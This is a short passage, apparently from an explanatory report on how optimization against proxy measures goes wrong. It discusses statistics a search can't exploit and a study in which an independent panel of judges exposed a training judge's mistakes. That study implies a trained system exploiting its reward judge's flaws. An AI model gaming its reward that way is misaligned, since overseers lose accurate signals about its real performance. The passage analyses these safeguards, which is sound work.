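| A second measure of the real goal | partly | yes, unless it shares the flaw | optimize for the second measure too |

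The entries in the last column describe two different processes. Within a single search, only the bar changes in response to the program's candidates. The other remedies become targets more slowly, as people see the result, change something and try again. Gençay recommends statistics that a search can't shift to its advantage, such as the monotone bar, and advises against letting a search respond to corrections for overlap.

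That advice protects a correction for luck, but a check on the measure itself must be more independent of the search. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of judges could reveal the training judge's mistakes because it took no part in training. If they had used the panel's scores as the reward, they would have needed other judges to check the result.
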